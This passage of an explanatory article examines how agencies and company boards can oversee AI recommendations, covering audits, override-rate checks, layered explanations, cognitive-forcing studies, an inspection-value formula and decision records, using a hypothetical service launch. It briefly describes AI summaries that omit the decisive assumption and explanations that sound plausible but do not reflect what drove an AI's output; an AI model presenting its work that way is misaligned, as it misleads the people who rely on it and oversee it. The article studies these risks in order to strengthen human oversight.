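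AI also makes the traditional duty to give reasons less reliable. Federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo warns that if judges simply require an agency to explain an AI's output, the agency may produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what drove the decision. He proposes that agencies instead keep a dossier on each important system, covering its purpose, data, test results, known weaknesses and every change. An agency would have to give notice when an update significantly changed the system's results, its reasoning or whom it affected. If independent auditors confirmed that the agency had met the required standards, judges would presume that the technical side of its decision was reasonable.

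This approach suits decisions that an agency makes thousands of times, such as disability claims, because auditors can compare many results. It is weaker for a single regulation, because an AI might pass every test and still use an unsuitable discount rate in that analysis. Caputo would also require agencies to explain value judgements such as the choice of discount rate. For a one-off decision, that requirement is probably more useful than the audit.

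The proposals also cover officials who approve an AI's recommendations without reviewing them. Caputo suggests that agencies audit approvals at random, check whether officials approve cases faster than anyone could read them, monitor how often they override the AI, and require written reasons for the most serious decisions.

Speed is the clearest of these signs. If an official approves a 60-page file in 40 seconds, she hasn't read it. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because an official may agree with the AI simply because it is right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a careful official catches every mistake. The chance that she never overrides it is:

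in 50 cases: 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

in 200 cases: 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

Fifty approvals in a row are therefore weak evidence against her, while 200 are much stronger. But no official catches every mistake, and if she catches half of them, the chance of 200 approvals in a row rises to about 13%, even though she reads every file. Disciplining officials for low override rates might also encourage them to reject sound recommendations to protect themselves.

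Written reasons have a different weakness, because an official could repeat the AI's arguments or have the AI write the whole justification. An agency could learn more by including a few test files with recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the official catches. The files would have to be invented, so that no real applicant loses a benefit because of the test.

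## How much explanation to show for which decision

The law sets a minimum for what leaders must examine, but a company must still decide how much of an AI's analysis to show them. It can present the analysis in layers instead of choosing between a summary and the full reasoning. The first layer is a page with the recommendation, its critical assumptions and what would reverse it. The second gives the evidence for each assumption and the arguments against it. The third is the full analysis, including the data, the calculations and the record of what the agent did.

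### A first page for the launch

The first page for the service launch could read like this:

> We recommend launching the service, which would cost $10 million and has a forecast gain of $2 million. We would advise against launching if any one of four assumptions is too optimistic. Customers must stay at least 2.5 years; we assume three, based on a sales presentation, but nobody has opened the cancellation records. At least 33,333 or so people must buy; we assume 40,000, based on a survey that measured interest, not orders. The margin must be at least $83.33 a year per customer; we assume $100, based on the partner firm's contract. We also assume no discount on later income, and the launch would lose money if the company applied one above 9.7% a year. Smaller shortfalls can also combine to cause a loss, which would be $280,000 if 36,000 customers stayed 2.7 years. Nobody has costed a trial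 in one city. You can change any of these figures in the linked calculator.

A leader can find the four assumptions in these 112 words in under a minute, and "we assume" marks each one as open to question. She needs the second layer to check them, so each line should link to its evidence, such as the survey's wording and the contract's clause on reopening the terms. She can't yet check the three years, but she knows which file to ask for.

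She can change an assumption only on a screen, because a printed copy has no calculator. The calculator must also show "launch" or "do not launch" beside the gain. On paper, she can use the thresholds to see whether a change would alter the recommendation, but only for one change at a time. Neither version lets her assess the trial in one city, which is a different option with its own costs.

A sensible reader of this page would probably postpone the vote until someone had looked at the cancellation records. The original summary included only the $2 million figure, so it gave her no reason to wait.

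### Revealing detail in stages

Designers call this approach progressive disclosure, which means showing the basics first and more on request. Early word processors used it to hide advanced controls from beginners, who then made fewer mistakes. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) applied it to AI explanations, using a program they built to rate how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version gave only an overall rating, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Before using them, the 74 participants expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, they were evenly split on which version they preferred.

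Nearly a quarter of the people who chose the plain version believed that it analyzed the text as a whole, but both versions only added up scores for single words. The plain version also hid the program's mistakes, such as treating "isolated" as unimportant when one writer considered it her most negative thought. A tidy first page can mislead a board in the same way, by letting directors imagine a more careful analysis than the one behind it. The first page therefore has to include the weaknesses, even though moving them further back would keep it simpler.

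Springer and Whittaker then proposed giving an explanation in steps, first one sentence, then the most influential words, then everything. They didn't test whether this improved anyone's judgement, and later work has mostly studied how people read such layers. Felder and colleagues report that the four experts who tried early versions of ReTrace, the system that sorts reasoning traces into phases, all started with the summaries and opened only selected parts. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) describes users who often read only the first sentence of a long text. Few readers may therefore see an assumption that appears only in the second layer.

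*Less or More* (2025) tested explanations on very small screens. People acted sooner on recommendations with structured explanations than on those with unstructured ones, and understood the reasons about as well. They were less satisfied when the system showed the structured explanation only some of the time. Board papers are very different from small screens, but giving critical assumptions a fixed place seems safer than letting the system determine when they appear.

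One experiment did measure accuracy at each stage. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They could revise their own answer each time:

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

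The explanation made people more confident but no more accurate. Opening the second layer could have the same effect on a leader, which is a reason to put the counterarguments there too.

An explanation can also take time away from checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's changes to a shift plan. When the changes came with explanations, people looked less at the plan and more at the explanations, and accepted about as many changes as they did without them. A leader who spends time reading why three years is reasonable has less time to ask about the records.

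### Committing to a view first

A company can also control when a leader sees the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide before seeing them, click to request them, or wait 30 seconds for them. The paper calls these obstacles "cognitive forcing" because they push people to think before accepting advice.

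When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who faced one of these obstacles followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw its advice at once. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8%. But people without AI found it 49% of the time, so the obstacles removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well (57% and 56%), which suggests the obstacles also led people to reject some good advice. Results for the three obstacles didn't differ significantly, so this experiment can't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

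Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three kinds of forcing reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimates before they saw an AI's. On average they then moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, whether or not this made them more accurate. An executive who wrote down two years, saw the AI's estimate of three and moved halfway would reach two and a half years, the break-even point for the launch, without any new evidence.

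Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people predicted student dropouts and could switch their answer when the AI disagreed. Doubling the time they had spent thinking about their first choice cut the odds of switching by 18%. The researchers warn that this could lead people to reject good advice as well as bad.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the problem by never showing people the AI's advice. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides without seeing what the AI chose. The researchers simulated the method using more than 41,000 existing human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage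 points on average.

The advantage came from cases in which the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person agreed with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. The method therefore suits frequent decisions in which the AI has a good record. For a single launch, a chief executive and an AI could agree because both assume that customers stay three years, and the executive would then not bring in a second person.

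Asking readers about an AI's assumptions is closer to what a board needs than asking them about its answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted flaw. Before giving their final view, some people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, some had to do both, and the rest did neither.

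People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was significant only compared with the what-if group. But when the researchers adjusted for the tasks and for differences between participants, the odds of an accurate judgement were less than half as high in the assumptions group as in the group with no prompt (odds ratio 0.45). The paper recommends the assumptions prompt, but the two analyses disagree too much to support a recommendation either way.

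On this evidence, a leader should still write down her view first, mainly to record what she thought before the AI influenced her. Writing it down does little to protect her against a wrong recommendation.

### When inspection pays

Opening the cancellation records costs time, and a company can't do the equivalent for every recommendation. A simple rule estimates what an inspection is worth:

value of inspecting = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × G − c

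| Term | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a critical assumption is false | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that inspection reveals this | 0.5 |
| L | Loss avoided if it does | $2 million |
| f | Chance of wrongly rejecting a sound recommendation | 0.05 |
| G | Gain lost by doing so | $2 million |
| c | Cost of inspecting, including delay | $5,000 |

For the launch:

0.2 × 0.5 × $2 million − 0.8 × 0.05 × $2 million − $5,000 = $200,000 − $80,000 − $5,000 = +$115,000

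If L and G are each only $2,000, as they might be for one customer's discount, the result is $200 − $80 − $5,000 = −$4,880. With the same chances and cost, inspection is worthwhile only when L and G are each above about $83,000.

Small decisions can still justify an inspection if they share an assumption. If 1,000 discounts of this size depend on the same belief about why customers leave, one inspection covers $2 million in discounts. The company should then examine that belief once and let staff approve each discount from a short page. For the launch, it should prepare all three layers and have someone open the records.

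The format of an explanation can change d, f and c, but not L or G, which depend on the decision, or p, which depends on whether the assumption is true. As with summaries and full traces, d depends on whether the page includes the assumption and whether the reader notices it. It also depends on whether a check then exposes the error. If those chances are 90%, 70% and 80%, d is their product, about 0.5. A better first page raises the first two chances, but only better evidence raises the third.

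The effort needed to check a recommendation also affects d, because people skip laborious checks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to engage with the task. A link that opens the right page of the contract could therefore reduce over-reliance more than a longer explanation of the margin.

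An explanation format can help people follow correct advice without helping them override wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the format changed how often people followed correct advice but had no detectable effect on how often they overrode wrong advice. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two-thirds of those. Two-sided arguments may make people less likely to follow correct advice. In the exam experiment with five formats, readers rejected more right answers when they saw two-sided arguments than when they saw full traces.

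A company can usually estimate L and G from its what-if table, and c from staff time. The three chances are much harder to estimate. The hardest is probably f, because a launch that the board rejects never produces a result to compare with the forecast. But a leader doesn't need exact figures. With the other values unchanged, inspecting the launch is worthwhile if p is above about 10%, if d is above about 21%, or if f is below about 12%. When nobody has opened the records, she may be quite sure that the chance of a false assumption is more than 10%, even if she has no idea whether it is 20% or 40%.

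### Who chooses the assumptions

An AI that chooses which assumptions go on the first page can leave out the one that matters, just as its summary did. Asking the reader to pick from a list doesn't solve this if the AI wrote the list. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that people chose from, although they could also enter their own.

The AI can draft the full list, but it is safer to have people decide what goes on the first page. For each assumption, someone who knows the subject and has no stake in the launch writes down a plausible range before seeing the break-even point. The assumption goes on the first page if its break-even point falls inside that range. For example, the head of customer service might give a range of 18 to 40 months for the length of stay. The break-even point of 30 months is inside that range, so the three-year assumption goes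 on the first page even if the AI ranked it twelfth.

This rule would leave out the margin, because the contract keeps it close to $100. The draft page includes it anyway because the margin depends on an outside firm, and a director may know something about that firm that the analyst doesn't. Assumptions about which options to compare have no range, so someone has to add them by hand.

The page should name the person who selected the assumptions it shows, and the second layer should list the ones that person left out and why. Before each major vote, the chairman could also pick one omitted assumption at random and ask for the evidence behind it. Nobody has tested this procedure, but it takes little effort and gives the selector a reason to be careful with the whole list.

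### What to record for later

A board that wants to learn from the launch needs to know what it assumed at the time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a record for accountants who use AI. The accountant first enters her own estimate, evidence and confidence. The record then links each of the AI's claims and assumptions to a particular version of a source. If a claim lacks support, she must enter an exception and later mark it as addressed, accepted with a reason, or grounds for withholding a decision. She then signs the conclusion.

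In their invented example, a loan calculation gives an expected loss of 12,000, but the accountant hasn't established whether the inputs suit the accounting rules. The record therefore includes the 12,000 but no conclusion. A board could likewise record the $2 million without drawing a conclusion from it until someone has looked at the cancellation records.

No one has yet tested whether accountants make better judgements with this record. Huang and colleagues point out that a mistaken first estimate can itself become an anchor, and that software can confirm that someone filled in a field but not that the reason in it is any good. A short version for the launch might look like this (the entries are invented):

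| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chief executive's estimate before reading the AI's | Two years |
| Value in the analysis, and who chose it | Three years, chosen by the agent from the March sales presentation |
| Exception | Nobody has opened the cancellation records |
| What the board did about it | Postponed the vote for a week |
| First test after launch | Share of customers who leave within 12 months |
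| Who reports the result | Head of customer service |

The company can first test the assumed three-year average stay after one year. If customers leave at a steady monthly rate, an average stay of three years means that about 29% leave in the first year. At the break-even stay of two and a half years, about 33% do. With tens of thousands of customers, the company could tell these rates apart, although a new service may lose people unusually fast at the start.

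The company should check each assumption separately from the profit. Suppose 60,000 people buy, and they stay two years:

60,000 × $100 × 2 − $10 million = $2 million

The launch earns exactly what the AI predicted, although the AI was wrong about both the number of customers and how long they would stay. Anyone who reviewed only the profit would count the three-year assumption as a success, and the next analysis might use it again.

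Over time, these records also provide estimates for the inspection rule. If 8 of the 40 critical assumptions in past recommendations proved false, 20% is a reasonable first guess for p. If reviewers caught 4 of those 8 before the decision, a first guess for d is 50%. The company needs to include recommendations it rejected and, where possible, find out how a competitor fared with something similar, because otherwise it will learn only from the assumptions it chose to act on.
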